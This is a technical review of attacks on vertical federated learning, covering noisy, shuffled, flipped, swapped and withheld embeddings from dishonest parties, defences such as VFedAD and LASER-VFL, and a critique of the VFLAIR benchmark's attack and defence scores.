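A noisy party can raise the training loss in two ways that need different remedies. In the table, training found the best weight for the data it received, and the remaining error reflects information that the noise destroyed and that more training would not recover.

Noise can also stop training from converging. When gradient descent fits one weight by minimising half the squared error, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate and s is the average square of the feature. With η = 0.5 and s = 1, the distance halves at every step. If the retailer adds noise with a variance of 9, s rises to 10 and the factor becomes 1 − 5 = −4. Each step then overshoots the best value and quadruples the weight's distance from it.

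If the bank lowers the learning rate to 0.1, the weight converges, but to 0.2 instead of 2, because the information is still missing. Divergence during training is therefore weak evidence of how much a noisy party has harmed the final model. Classifiers are less prone to diverge this way because, with a sigmoid and cross-entropy, the gradient the bank returns always lies between −1 and 1, however extreme the retailer's contribution.

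### Random failure and shuffled records

Noise added to a feature leaves some of the original value in place. *VFedAD* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes cruder corruptions, derived by following data from collection through storage to use. In random failure, random values replace a party's samples with a certain probability, whether because of broken sensors, faulty transmission or an unsophisticated attacker. In random mismatch, some of one party's records are in the wrong order, so they no longer line up with the other parties'. An attacker can cause this by shuffling the records, but so can poor alignment of customer IDs. The third category, targeted tampering, covers data that an attacker alters to follow a chosen distribution, for instance by replacing some users' faces with a particular face.

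Mismatch is harder to spot than noise because every value is genuine. Lai and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a supermarket with a shared customer, Bob, who has diabetes. His blood sugar is high in the hospital's data, and he probably buys fewer sweets. After a shuffle, Bob's blood sugar is paired with another customer's purchases. Noise as strong as the signal would double the variance of the supermarket's data, but a shuffle leaves its average, variance and range unchanged, so no check on that data alone can reveal the problem.

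Mismatched records still shrink a fitted weight much as noise does. If a party shuffles a share p of its records throughout training, those records add nothing on average to the feature's covariance with the target, but the feature's variance stays the same, so the fitted weight is (1 − p)β. Shuffling half the records halves the weight, as does noise with the same variance as the signal. A retailer does more harm if it trains honestly and sends other people's records afterwards. In the example behind the last table, the mean squared error would then be 8, twice the bank's error with no retailer.

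#### Detecting a mismatch between parties

The damage lies in the relationship between the parties' data, so Lai and colleagues measure that relationship using mutual information, which is how much knowing one party's data reduces uncertainty about another's. Suppose two parties each hold one yes-or-no feature, each answer is equally common, and the two features always agree. The mutual information is then 1 bit. If one party shuffles half its records, the features agree only 75% of the time and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits.

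Lai and colleagues state as a theorem that random failure, random mismatch and targeted tampering each reduce the mutual information between parties. They checked this on Caltech-7 by estimating the mutual information for every pair of parties, and the total fell as the share of poisoned samples rose. The theorem holds only if the parties' data are related before the corruption, because mutual information can't fall below zero.

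Their detector, VFedAD, runs before the main training and removes suspicious samples. It has three steps:

1. **Keep what the parties share.** Each party trains a network to turn its records into representations. Contrastive learning makes the two parties' representations of the same customer resemble each other more than they resemble those of other customers.
2. **Discard the rest.** Further networks learn to predict one party's representation from another's. Predicting every party from every other would take M(M − 1) networks for M parties, so Lai and colleagues arrange the parties in a ring and predict each from the one before. Ten parties then need 10 networks instead of 90.
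3. **Score each sample.** The score adds the sample's distance from its nearest neighbours to the error of the cross-party predictions. A high score suggests poisoning.

The second part of the score should catch a mismatch, since the shopping predicted from Bob's blood sugar will differ from the shopping record paired with it. Lai and colleagues report that VFedAD detects all three kinds of poisoning accurately, even in complex data.

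The method's main limit is that it relies on shared information. A bank brings in a retailer largely for information the bank lacks, and step 2 is designed to discard it. A retailer could corrupt features that bear on repayment but have no counterpart in the bank's data, and the cross-party predictions would look normal. The bank also has to trust the retailer to honestly run the network that produces the retailer's representations.

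### Flipped embeddings

An attacker can do better than random corruption, still without a gradient, by using its own embedding as a guide. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *CoPur*, introduced the distributed feature-flipping attack, in which malicious party i sends

h_i = −Amplification × l_i

in place of its true embedding l_i. The attacker needs no labels, no training data, no knowledge of the model and nothing from the other parties. Liu, Xie and colleagues tested amplifications of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

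With an amplification of 1, the attack reverses the sign of the retailer's contribution, from 0.7 to −0.7. The sum becomes 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and the probability of repayment falls from 0.75 to 0.43, so the bank wrongly predicts a default. With an amplification of 3, the contribution is −2.1 and the probability is 0.15, so the bank is fairly confident in its wrong prediction.

Flipping works because an informative party's embedding usually points towards the right answer. The same fact lets a retailer guess which way to push its contribution at inference. Flipping also works with several classes and a softmax output. If the retailer's contributions to three classes are (3, 1, 0), flipping changes them to (−3, −1, 0), and the retailer now favours the class it had found least likely. Amplification matters when the other parties have strong evidence, since the flipped contribution must outweigh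 theirs.

The argument is less clear for a trainable top model with several layers. For example, some local models produce only positive embeddings, so a negative one is unlike any input the top model was trained on. The top model's output is then hard to predict, though we have no particular reason to expect it to be correct.

Liu, Xie and colleagues designed the attack to evade a defence in which the server learns the patterns that normal embeddings follow and projects every incoming set of embeddings onto them. This projection removes most random noise. For example, if normal embeddings fill only 10 of 100 dimensions, it leaves on average a tenth of the noise's squared length. Flipping adds −(1 + Amplification) × l_i to the true embedding l_i. Because the added term is a multiple of the embedding itself, it correlates with the normal patterns, and the projection can't easily separate it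 from the true embedding. In the tests, accuracy under the existing defences fell sharply as the amplification grew.

High amplification makes the attack easier to detect, because the server can measure that an embedding is 20 times its usual length. An amplification of 1 leaves the length unchanged, so a limit on length would not stop the attack.

The tests covered only inference. The scenario was a set of sensors with one owner, who can protect them during training, rather than a group of separate firms. In one dataset, ExtraSensory, ten parties were made from the sensors of a phone and a watch, and the task was to tell whether the user was sitting. The restriction to inference also makes sense for rival firms. If a party flips its embeddings from the start of training, the model learns weights with the opposite sign, so the flip does no lasting harm.

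### Swapped clusters

That last fact suggests the reverse attack, in which a party can teach the model a false relationship and then behave honestly. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) does this by swapping whole groups of samples during training. The "views" are the parties' different features of the same sample.

In this two-party set-up, the attacker sees only its own features but has a small set of labelled samples. It trains an encoder on its data, sorts the results into clusters that roughly match the classes, and measures the distances between the cluster centres. For each training sample, it sends data from the cluster furthest from the sample's own. The server trains on these false pairings. At inference the attacker sends the correct embeddings, and the model misclassifies them.

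Flipping a feature differs from randomly mismatching records because the swap is consistent. In the regression example, random shuffling shrinks the weight towards zero, so the model stops using the retailer's data. If the retailer always sends the opposite of the true value, the model learns a weight of −2 instead of 2. When the retailer then starts sending true values, the mean squared error is 16, four times what it would be with no retailer.

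Tasneem compared several ways of swapping on MNIST:

| Swap during training | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 88.71% |
| Random clusters | 71.69% |
| Clusters in rotation | 75.99% |
| Most distant clusters | 46.04% |

Swapping individual samples at random does less damage than any swap of whole clusters, which fits the explanation. In the main experiment, the most-distant swap lowered accuracy to 42.3% on MNIST, 45.7% on FashionMNIST and 65.6% on UCI-HAR, a dataset of human activity recordings.

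The paper does not report the model's accuracy without an attack, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Two-party models in VFLAIR reach about 97% on MNIST, which suggests a loss of around 50 points, but the models may differ. The paper also does not explain why the same swap gives 42.3% in one experiment and 46.04% in another. Tasneem presented this short paper in the undergraduate consortium of the AAAI 2026 conference, and no larger study has yet confirmed its figures.

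The attack uses labels but no gradient. With labels for 0.5% of the MNIST samples, the attacker reduced accuracy to 78.2%, and with labels for 10%, to 31.1%. Better labels give cleaner clusters, but the damage doesn't depend only on how clean the clusters are. The attacker's clusters matched the true classes about equally well on MNIST and UCI-HAR (87%), yet the joint model stayed far more accurate on UCI-HAR.

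The defences in the experiment did almost nothing. Clipping large gradients left accuracy unchanged on all three datasets, and an autoencoder that looked for abnormal embeddings detected at most 1.5% of the attack. This is unsurprising, because each embedding is a normal one from a different sample. The bank could instead test the finished model on held-out customers, which is simpler and might work better. If the retailer has gone back to sending correct embeddings by then, the bank will see the poor accuracy before it uses the model. To avoid this, the retailer would have to keep swapping embeddings until the testing was over.

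Tasneem calls for defences that check whether the parties' views agree. VFedAD already does this, but the experiment did not include VFedAD, and it may not catch this attack because a consistent swap replaces one regular relationship with another. Two evenly split yes-or-no features that always disagree have the same mutual information, 1 bit, as two that always agree. If the attacker swaps clusters in matched pairs throughout the training data, VFedAD's cross-party predictors can learn the false pairing too, and the swapped samples will look normal. VFedAD would be more likely to catch the attack if only some of the samples were swapped, or if the bank had a set of records it knew to be correctly matched.

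## Missing features: when a party's output does not arrive

A passive party can also attack by sending nothing, which is called a missing-feature attack. This usually does less harm than sending a false embedding, but it is easier to excuse because embeddings also go missing for innocent reasons.

A party's output may not arrive because a connection drops or a sensor breaks. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues) uses phone and watch recordings in which users could refuse access to the microphone or their location. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) points out that a firm can leave the partnership after training, which removes its features permanently. Many of one firm's customers also have no record at the other. *Deep Latent Variable Model Based Vertical Federated Learning with Flexible Alignment* (Hong, Park and Hwang,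 2026) cites a survey that found only 0.2% of potential vertical partners could match their records completely.

### Fault or sabotage

The bank can inspect a false embedding, but when an embedding is missing, it knows only that no reply came before the deadline. The cause could be a slow network, a crashed server or a deliberate refusal. Auditing the retailer's computation, as Huang and colleagues want, doesn't help when there is no output to examine.

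The pattern of absences over many customers tells the bank more. Hong and colleagues apply the standard statistical categories to vertical federated learning:

- **Missing completely at random.** Absence has nothing to do with the data. A faulty router, for example, drops replies regardless of the customer.
- **Missing at random.** Absence may depend on values that the model can observe. The retailer might have no shops in some towns, and the bank knows where its customers live.
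- **Missing not at random.** Absence may also depend on the missing values themselves. The retailer might say nothing about customers whose purchases suggest financial trouble.

Deliberate silence usually belongs in the last category, because the retailer chooses when to stay silent based on features the bank never receives. Once the bank knows who repaid, which takes a year or two for a loan, it can check whether the customers the retailer stayed silent about defaulted more often than the bank's own data predicted. A positive result wouldn't prove malice, because an accidental fault can also depend on the missing data, for example if the retailer's system times out on long purchase histories.

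### Choosing whom to silence

*CoPur* gives the attack a formal definition. There are M parties, and the attacker can compromise at most a fraction α of them. Let Ω be the set of parties that still send embeddings and Ωᶜ the set that the attacker silences. A non-targeted attacker solves

max over Ωᶜ of ℓ(F(h_Ω), y), subject to |Ωᶜ| ≤ αM

where F is the top model, h_Ω the embeddings that arrive and y the true label. In the targeted version, the attacker minimises the loss for a label it has chosen. Liu, Xie and colleagues mention damaged sensors and disconnection as possible causes, so their model also covers faults, but a fault rarely hits the worst possible set. With ten parties there are 120 ways to lose three, so three random failures have a 1 in 120 chance of being the most harmful three.

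The definition suits an attacker who can reach several parties, such as the outsider in the channel attack by Yao and colleagues. That outsider could block messages even if they were authenticated. A dishonest retailer can withhold only its own outputs, so it chooses which customers to withhold them for.

Liu, Xie and colleagues found the missing-feature attack "not very effective" on its own, as did the VFLAIR benchmark, and they tested it in combination with other attacks. On the phone and watch data, one party sent embeddings designed to force the wrong label, and the unprotected model's accuracy was 40.4%. Silencing the audio party as well gave 38.3%. The standard deviations were about 16 points, so silencing that party added no measurable harm. The test silenced the same party throughout, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by silencing whichever party's absence did the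 most damage on each sample.

Papers cite different sources for this attack. The survey that lists the three forms of non-targeted attack credits it to *RVFR*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues. *RVFR* considers a targeted backdoor during training and adversarial embeddings at inference, but it tests only the backdoor and doesn't discuss absent embeddings. The survey may have relied on a longer version of *RVFR* submitted to a conference. A later paper on graph models by Yang et al. credits *CoPur*, which is the safer reference because it defines the attack.

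### Why silence is weak, and what timing adds

If the bank replaces a missing embedding with zeros, this has the same effect as the feature-flipping attack with an amplification of 0. In the running example, losing the retailer's 0.7 leaves only the bank's 0.4. The probability of repayment falls from 0.75 to 0.60, but the prediction is still correct.

If the bank's contribution is −0.2 instead, the sum with the retailer is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. Without the retailer, the sum is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45, so the bank wrongly predicts a default. With zero-filling and a fixed sigmoid, a missing output from the retailer changes the prediction only when the retailer's contribution has the opposite sign to the bank's and a larger magnitude.

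The regression example from the last section, in which the target is 2x and only the retailer holds x, shows how much the timing of missing output matters. If the retailer trains honestly and then sends no output for any record, the mean squared error is 4, half the error that shuffled records caused.

Now suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the retailer sends no output for only 10% of customers. If it chooses them at random, the error is 0.40. If it chooses those with the most extreme values of x, the error is 1.76. With half the customers missing, the error is 2.0 for a random choice and 3.7 for the most extreme values. The retailer needs only its own features to pick out the extreme customers.

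In classification, a fully informed attacker can leave the bank worse off than it would be with no partner. Suppose the joint model is right about 90 of 100 customers, and the bank alone would be right about 80. For 13 customers only the joint model is right, and for 3 only the bank is. If the retailer's output is missing for ten random customers, the bank loses one correct prediction on average, but it loses ten if the attacker chooses them from the 13. If the output is missing for all 13, only 77 predictions are correct, fewer than the bank's 80 alone, because the retailer's output still arrives for the 3 customers it causes the joint model to get wrong. To find the 13, the attacker would have to know the true labels and the bank's contributions.

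### Waiting, discarding and filling in

The bank can wait for the retailer's output. During training, every other party then has to wait too, so one unresponsive party can halt the run. *Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data* (2024) reports that the standard split network "cannot train at all when there are any faults", although minor adjustments let it tolerate some. At inference, the bank can't wait long if it has to approve a card payment within a time limit.

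Another option is to discard any sample with a missing output. With four parties that each miss 10% of samples independently, only 66% of the samples are complete. If each misses half, only 6% are. Discarding samples shrinks the training set, and also distorts it if an attacker chooses which outputs go missing.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers defaulted. The retailer identifies defaulters from the gradients in the first pass over the data and then withholds 80 of them. The bank now trains on 920 customers, 20 of whom defaulted. In a well-specified logistic regression with an intercept, this leaves the feature weights roughly unchanged but raises every score by ln 5, or about 1.6. A customer with a 27% chance of repaying would appear to have a 65% chance. But the bank has the labels in training, so it can compare the default rates of the customers it kept and those it dropped.

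Discarding a sample at inference means giving no answer. Valdeira and colleagues replaced each missing answer with a random guess, which explains most of the accuracy loss they report for the standard vertical model. On CIFAR-10, with four parties and 10% of the blocks missing, its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 60.5%. A model that is right 89.7% of the time on the 66% of images with all four blocks, and guesses among ten classes on the rest, should have an accuracy of about 62%.

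Replacing the missing output with zeros keeps the sample. In training, the bank then predicts 0.60 instead of 0.75 for the customer in the running example, so the gradient is −0.40 instead of −0.25. This gradient updates only the bank's local model, which learns to account for more of the prediction by itself. The retailer's weight need not shrink, however. In the regression example, replacing randomly missing values with zeros reduces the feature's variance and its covariance with the target by the same proportion, so the fitted weight stays at 2. Noise in the retailer's data shrinks its weight, but occasional absence does so only if the bank's own features overlap with the retailer's.

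Zero is also an arbitrary value unless the embeddings are centred on it. Suppose most customers repay and the retailer's average contribution is 0.3. Inserting this average corrects the case in which the bank contributes −0.2, because the sum becomes 0.1. But the sum is also 0.1 for a customer for whom the retailer would have sent −1.7, so the bank approves a loan that zero-filling would have refused. A retailer that knows the bank's rule for filling in missing values can withhold its output for the customers where that rule gives the worst result.

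The bank may also have an old embedding for the same customer. In training, old embeddings go out of date quickly because the retailer's weights keep changing. At inference the weights are fixed, so an old embedding is wrong only to the extent that the customer has changed. That makes it a good substitute during a random outage. The method doesn't help with new customers, though, and a saboteur could withhold embeddings for the customers whose behaviour has recently changed.

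### Training for every combination of parties

The bank can instead train a model that works with whichever parties reply. Training a separate model for each combination of parties would achieve this, but it requires 2^K − 1 models for K parties, or 15 for four parties and 255 for eight.

#### Party-wise dropout

Sun, Du and colleagues propose a cheaper method in *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (2023). In each training round, the active party randomly omits each passive party k with probability p_k and puts zeros in place of its embeddings. This stops the top model from depending too heavily on one party. With one bank and one retailer, the expected loss for a customer is

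(1 − p) × loss with both + p × loss with the bank alone

In the running example, the two losses are 0.29 and 0.51, so with p = 0.1 the expected loss is 0.31. Sun and colleagues suggest setting p_k based on the probability that party k will quit.

That is sensible if departures are random. If the retailer chooses which customers to withhold, the formula gives too little weight to those customers' losses, because it weights every customer's loss without the retailer at only 10%. A higher p would help, but the method would still minimise an average over random absences, while the attacker looks for the worst ones.

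#### LASER-VFL

Valdeira and colleagues' method, LASER-VFL, handles missing embeddings in both training and inference. Each party has a local model and its own top model, called a fusion model. Parties send their embeddings to one another, and each fusion model takes the average of those that arrive. If only the bank has labels, the other parties don't need fusion models.

Averaging keeps the input at a similar scale however many parties reply. In the running example, the bank's fusion model would receive (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55 with the retailer and 0.4 without it, whereas a sum would fall from 1.1 to 0.4. But averaging doesn't replace lost evidence, so if the bank's contribution were −0.2 instead, the input would still change from positive to negative when the retailer is absent.

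The parties share the same local models across all combinations, so K local models and K fusion models are enough. There are still K × 2^(K−1) predictions to train, because each party can combine its embedding with any subset of the others. LASER-VFL trains on a sample of them:

1. The parties choose a batch in which every sample has the same parties present.
2. Each party randomly picks one combination of each size that includes itself. With four parties present, it picks itself alone, one pair, one group of three and the full group.
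3. It computes the loss for each, multiplied by a weight that corrects for the sampling, and returns the gradients to the other parties.

With K parties present, the weight for a combination of size i is (1/i) × C(K − 1, i − 1), where C(K − 1, i − 1) is the number of combinations of that size that include a given party. For four parties, the weights are 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.25. The weight for pairs is 1.5 because each party samples one of its three possible pairs, so it multiplies the loss by 3, then divides by 2 because both members of a pair train on it. With eight parties, each step computes 64 losses per sample instead of 1,024.

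In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each of four parties held a quarter of every image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Missing" is the probability that a party's block is absent.

| Method | None missing | 10% missing at inference | 50% missing at inference | 50% missing in training and at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | 76.1 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| Standard vertical model | 89.7 | 60.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
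| Vote among separate local models | 86.4 | 85.2 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| One model per combination | 89.4 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 68.4 |
| Party-wise dropout | 89.4 | 88.1 | 81.8 | 72.4 |
| LASER-VFL | 91.5 | 90.5 | 83.8 | 79.4 |

When a tenth of the blocks are missing, a model trained to handle missing blocks scores about one point lower. LASER-VFL also outperforms the standard model when no blocks are missing, which Valdeira and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect like that of dropout. Its lead over party-wise dropout is small when the training data are complete and larger when half the training blocks are missing.

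Training one model per combination of parties can make predictions worse when more features arrive. With half the blocks missing in training, those models scored 54.9% on complete test images but 68.4% when half the blocks were missing, because the model for all four parties was trained on very few complete samples.

On Credit, a set of card-payment records, LASER-VFL's F1 score fell from 46.5 to 43.7 when half the blocks were missing at inference, while party-wise dropout's fell from 44.4 to 32.7. On HAPT, a set of human-activity recordings, party-wise dropout scored 75.1% with half the blocks missing, below the 82.1% that parties achieved on their own. So a model that fills gaps with zeros can do worse than one that ignores the other parties.

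#### What the convergence theorem covers

Valdeira and colleagues also prove that training converges. If J is the training loss, θ_t the weights after t steps and η the learning rate, then over T steps

average of E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηC(σ_b² + Kσ_s²)

Δ is the gap between the starting loss and its lower bound, and C limits how quickly the gradient can change. σ_b² and σ_s² bound the variance from sampling batches and combinations. With a suitable learning rate, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve it. If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, a stronger condition on its shape, it converges geometrically to a neighbourhood of its minimum.

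Valdeira and colleagues assume that data are missing completely at random, and the theorem concerns the expected loss over random patterns of absence. If the retailer withholds data on selected customers, gradient descent may still converge, but on a loss that gives those customers too little weight. The theorem also does not bound the errors that selective withholding can cause at inference. Even in the paper's least uniform test, where each party had its own randomly drawn probability of absence, absence did not depend on the sample's content.

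#### Networks that keep changing

Real outages also tend to last. The paper on decoupled training simulates this with separate probabilities of failing and rejoining. In one experiment with four data-holding parties, the fault rate was 0.3 and the rejoin rate was 0.1. If these apply independently at each request, a party is available 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of the time in the long run, and a failure lasts ten requests on average. The decoupled method's performance declined gradually under faults, but the tests included no faults at inference or while the model learned from labels.

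In *Robust Collaborative Inference with Vertically Split Data Over Dynamic Device Environments* (2023), Ganguli, Zhou and colleagues study two kinds of fault in networks of devices. A device fault stops a party from sending anything, while a communication fault breaks a link between two devices. During training, they drop whole parties for device faults and individual links for communication faults, both at a rate of 30% in the main experiments. With 16 devices, this made the models more accurate when faults occurred at test time.

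The devices can also gossip, exchanging information at inference until they reach a consensus. This helped even when the training dropout rate was 100%, so that each device had learned alone. Gossip lets a message take other routes around a broken link, but it can't recover features that a device withholds. These tests used random faults, so an attacker who chose which links to cut could do more harm than random faults at a 30% dropout rate.

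### Estimating what the missing party would have sent

Other methods estimate the missing features from those present. *FedCVT* (2020) estimates representations for missing features so that two parties can train on customers they don't share. *X-VFL* (2025) has a Cross Completion module that reconstructs a party's missing features from other parties' information, during both training and inference. Its Decision Subspace Alignment module adds a loss that keeps reconstructed features consistent with real ones in the space where the model makes its decision. This module also aligns each party's features with the average over all parties, which lets a party predict alone.

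Reconstruction works to the extent that the parties' data overlap. Suppose customers who look risky to the bank usually look risky to the retailer too, so that a bank contribution of −0.2 suggests a retailer contribution of −0.3. For the customer in the example, the retailer's true contribution is 0.7, so using the estimate of −0.3 lowers the probability of repayment to 0.38, compared with 0.45 under zero-filling. Because the estimate comes from the bank's own data, it can't correct the bank's prediction with information that only the retailer has. If the retailer sends no output for customers who differ from the usual pattern, reconstruction will fail in the cases where the bank needs it most.

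*Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning with Tensor Decomposition for Data Missing Features* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a slightly different problem, in which values are missing from a party's own table. In its method, MFVFL, each party fills its own gaps and sends an embedding. The server then passes the embeddings through a low-rank tensor network, which describes the relationships between parties' features with a small number of components. Liao and colleagues prove convergence and report clear gains on six datasets, especially when many values are missing. The method suits honest parties with incomplete records, but the convergence proof doesn't rule out a dishonest party filling its gaps with arbitrary values.

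Hong and colleagues come closest to modelling deliberate absence. Their method, FALSE-VFL, learns a probabilistic model in which hidden variables generate every party's features. Each party present sends a mean and a variance for the hidden variables, and the active party combines them to make its prediction. One version assumes that data are missing at random, while the other also models how absence depends on the features, including the missing ones.

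FALSE-VFL beat every competitor in 160 of 168 combinations of four datasets, six patterns of absence in training and seven at inference. Its average lead over the next-best method was 9.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that it can cope with varied patterns, including some it didn't see in training. However, an attacker can train honestly and then switch to whichever pattern of absence does the most damage, and the model has no data from which to learn that pattern in advance. In FALSE-VFL, the active party also sends sampled hidden variables to the passive parties and uses the probabilities they return, so a dishonest passive party can falsify those probabilities too.

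The bank can avoid the problem at inference by not consulting the retailer. *Improving Availability of Vertical Federated Learning* (Ren, Yang and Chen, 2022) treats the other parties' features as privileged information, available in training but not afterwards, and transfers what is learned from them to a model that needs only local data. A missing output at inference can't affect such a model, even if an attacker chooses the timing, but the bank also gives up the retailer's current data when the retailer is honest. In Valdeira and colleagues' tests on HAPT, a similar method, VFedTrans, scored about 82% regardless of what was missing. LASER-VFL scored 94.2% with all parties present and 89.0% with half the blocks randomly missing at inference.

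## How much damage has been measured

The figures in the earlier sections come from different models, datasets and attackers, so they don't show which attack does the most harm. Zou and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, VFLAIR, tests noisy-sample and missing-feature attacks under the same conditions, alongside six attacks that steal labels, two that reconstruct features and one targeted backdoor. It omits perturbations computed from the gradient, so it covers only two of the three forms of non-targeted attack.

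Missing-feature attacks appeared weak in the experiments. This finding is probably right for the conditions tested, but the attack score understates damage that is spread over many samples, and the defence score can rise when a defence makes the model worse.

### What the benchmark ran

Most of the attack tests used one active and one passive party, with a fixed softmax as the top model. Zou and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

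| Dataset | Active party's features | Passive party's features | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half of each digit | The other half | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of each photograph | The other half | 79.0% |
| NUS-WIDE | 634 measurements of a web image | The image's tags, from the 1,000 most common | 88.7% |

In the noisy-sample attack, the passive party added noise to 1% of the test samples. In the missing-feature attack, it replaced its embedding with zeros for a quarter of them.

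VFLAIR's detailed settings apply both attacks at inference, although its workflow appendix conflicts with this. Its figures therefore measure how much the attacks degrade predictions from a model trained without them. They don't show whether attacks during training would slow convergence or damage the weights.

### The attack score

For non-targeted attacks, Zou and colleagues define the attack score as

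accuracy on all samples − accuracy on attacked samples

"All samples" appears to include the attacked ones. If so, the score shrinks as the attack spreads. Suppose the attacker corrupts a randomly chosen share p of the samples, and the model's accuracy is c on the clean samples and a on the attacked ones. Overall accuracy is (1 − p)c + pa, so the score is

(1 − p)(c − a)

In an invented example, clean accuracy is 0.80 and attacked accuracy is 0.50. The attack lowers accuracy on the affected samples by 30 percentage points, however many samples it affects. The score is 0.297 if the attacker corrupts 1% of samples, 0.225 at 25% and 0.15 at 50%. It falls to zero if the attacker corrupts every sample, even though the damage is then greatest.

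Averaging accuracy over all images barely changes the measured effect of VFLAIR's noisy samples, but it understates the effect of missing features. The missing-feature attack scored below 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a loss of up to 13 points on the affected images, from 79% to about 66%. Since the attack affected only a quarter of the images, overall accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

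Zou and colleagues contrast this with four attacks that scored above 0.97, but those scores measure different things. Three of the attacks steal labels, and their scores measure how well the attacker infers them. The fourth reconstructs features, and its score is 1 minus the mean squared error. Features run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who guessed 0.5 for every feature would score at least 0.75 without learning anything. A non-targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that reduced the model to guessing among ten classes would score only about 0.69, or 0.52 if it hit a quarter of the images.

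The benchmark's discussion of strong and weak attacks gives no numbers for noisy samples, whose scores appear only in charts, but the tables of defence scores allow a rough estimate of the damage.

### What the defence score rewards

Zou and colleagues rate each defence by its distance from an ideal one, which would reduce the attack score to zero and leave the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged. If A is the attack score, M the main-task accuracy with the defence and M* the accuracy without it, then

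D = √((1 − β)A² + β(M − M*)²)

defence score = 1/(1 + D)

The weight β, which Zou and colleagues set to 0.5, balances stopping the attack against preserving accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1.

A defence can improve its score by making the model worse, because the attack score, A, falls when accuracy drops on clean samples as well as when it rises on attacked ones. In the invented example, with few samples attacked, the undefended model has an attack score of 0.30 and a defence score of 0.83. If a defence cuts clean accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60 without raising accuracy on attacked samples, the attack score falls to 0.10 and the defence score rises to 0.86.

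With β = 0.5, a defence that does not raise attacked accuracy scores highest when it lowers clean accuracy by half the gap between the two, here from 0.80 to 0.65. Its score is then 0.87. A useful defence that kept clean accuracy at 0.80 and raised attacked accuracy from 0.50 to 0.59 would get the same score.

Zou and colleagues checked whether changing β altered their ranking of defences across all four types of attack, and found little effect until β reached about 0.9. The attack score is still flawed, because it falls when clean accuracy does. Publishing clean accuracy and attacked accuracy side by side would avoid the problem.

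#### Estimating the damage from noise

The weakest defences in the benchmark should hardly affect the model, so their scores roughly indicate the damage without a defence. For gradient noise and distance correlation at a strength of 0.0001, the average defence score against the two non-targeted attacks was about 0.82 on MNIST and 0.83 on NUS-WIDE, and ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

If these defences left ordinary accuracy unchanged and the two attacks were equally strong, the attack scores were about 0.31 on MNIST, 0.29 on NUS-WIDE and 0.07 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10. If one attack was stronger, the average was somewhat higher. If missing features also scored below 0.1 on MNIST, noise must have scored roughly 0.6 or more, which would mean the model classified fewer than 40% of the noisy digits correctly. These estimates come from averaged scores, but they suggest that VFLAIR's very large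 noise seriously reduced accuracy on the few samples it was added to.

### General-purpose defences

Five of VFLAIR's eight defences faced the non-targeted attacks. Their main purpose is to stop data leaking or to block backdoors:

- **Gaussian and Laplace noise.** The active party limits the length of each gradient and adds random noise before returning it. The two versions differ in the distribution of the noise.
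- **Gradient sparsification.** The active party sets the gradient elements closest to zero to exactly zero. The tests dropped between 95% and 99.5% of them.
- **Distance correlation.** Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. The defence adds a penalty to the training loss when a party's embeddings depend strongly on the labels.
- **Mutual-information regularisation (MID).** This also penalises embeddings that carry information about the labels, but uses mutual information as the measure. Zou, Liu and Zhang proposed it in the paper that defined the noisy-sample attack.

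The table gives each defence's average score against the two non-targeted attacks, from its weakest setting to its strongest. MID's weakest setting has a penalty of zero.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.820 to 0.821 | 0.899 to 0.908 | 0.829 to 0.868 |
| Laplace noise | 0.824 to 0.886 | 0.908 to 0.906 | 0.829 to 0.860 |
| Sparsification | 0.827 to 0.845 | 0.930 to 0.928 | 0.839 to 0.842 |
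| Distance correlation | 0.816 to 0.824 | 0.956 to 0.925 | 0.829 to 0.805 |
| MID | 0.868 to 0.903 | 0.929 to 0.928 | 0.841 to 0.871 |

MID has the best record, and Zou and colleagues report that it preserved ordinary accuracy better than most of its competitors. But on MNIST, more than half of its advantage over a near-absent defence remained when the penalty was set to zero, so something else in the method must account for that part. MID's best score on MNIST, 0.909, is also compatible with a fall of up to 14 points in ordinary accuracy.

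The distance correlation defence had little effect on MNIST and worsened the score on NUS-WIDE. Zou and colleagues consider this reasonable because the defence was not meant for attacks that remove information from what a party sends.

At a strength of 0.0001, distance correlation had the highest non-targeted score of any setting on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on MNIST. At 0.01, its score on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.956 to 0.898. Each run on these two datasets had only 100 noisy test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points in one run, or about 2 points over five independent runs. Sampling error of that size doesn't seem enough to explain these differences. Small differences between defences on CIFAR-10 are therefore poor grounds for choosing one.

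#### Protection by ignoring a partner

These defences change how the model learns, but both attacks happen after training, so the defences can't identify a noisy embedding or restore a missing one. If they help, it is probably by making the joint model depend less on the passive party. With noisy gradients, for example, the retailer's local model learns less about repayment, and MID penalises it for sending embeddings that reveal the label. A retailer that contributes less can do less damage, but an honest one is also less useful to the bank.

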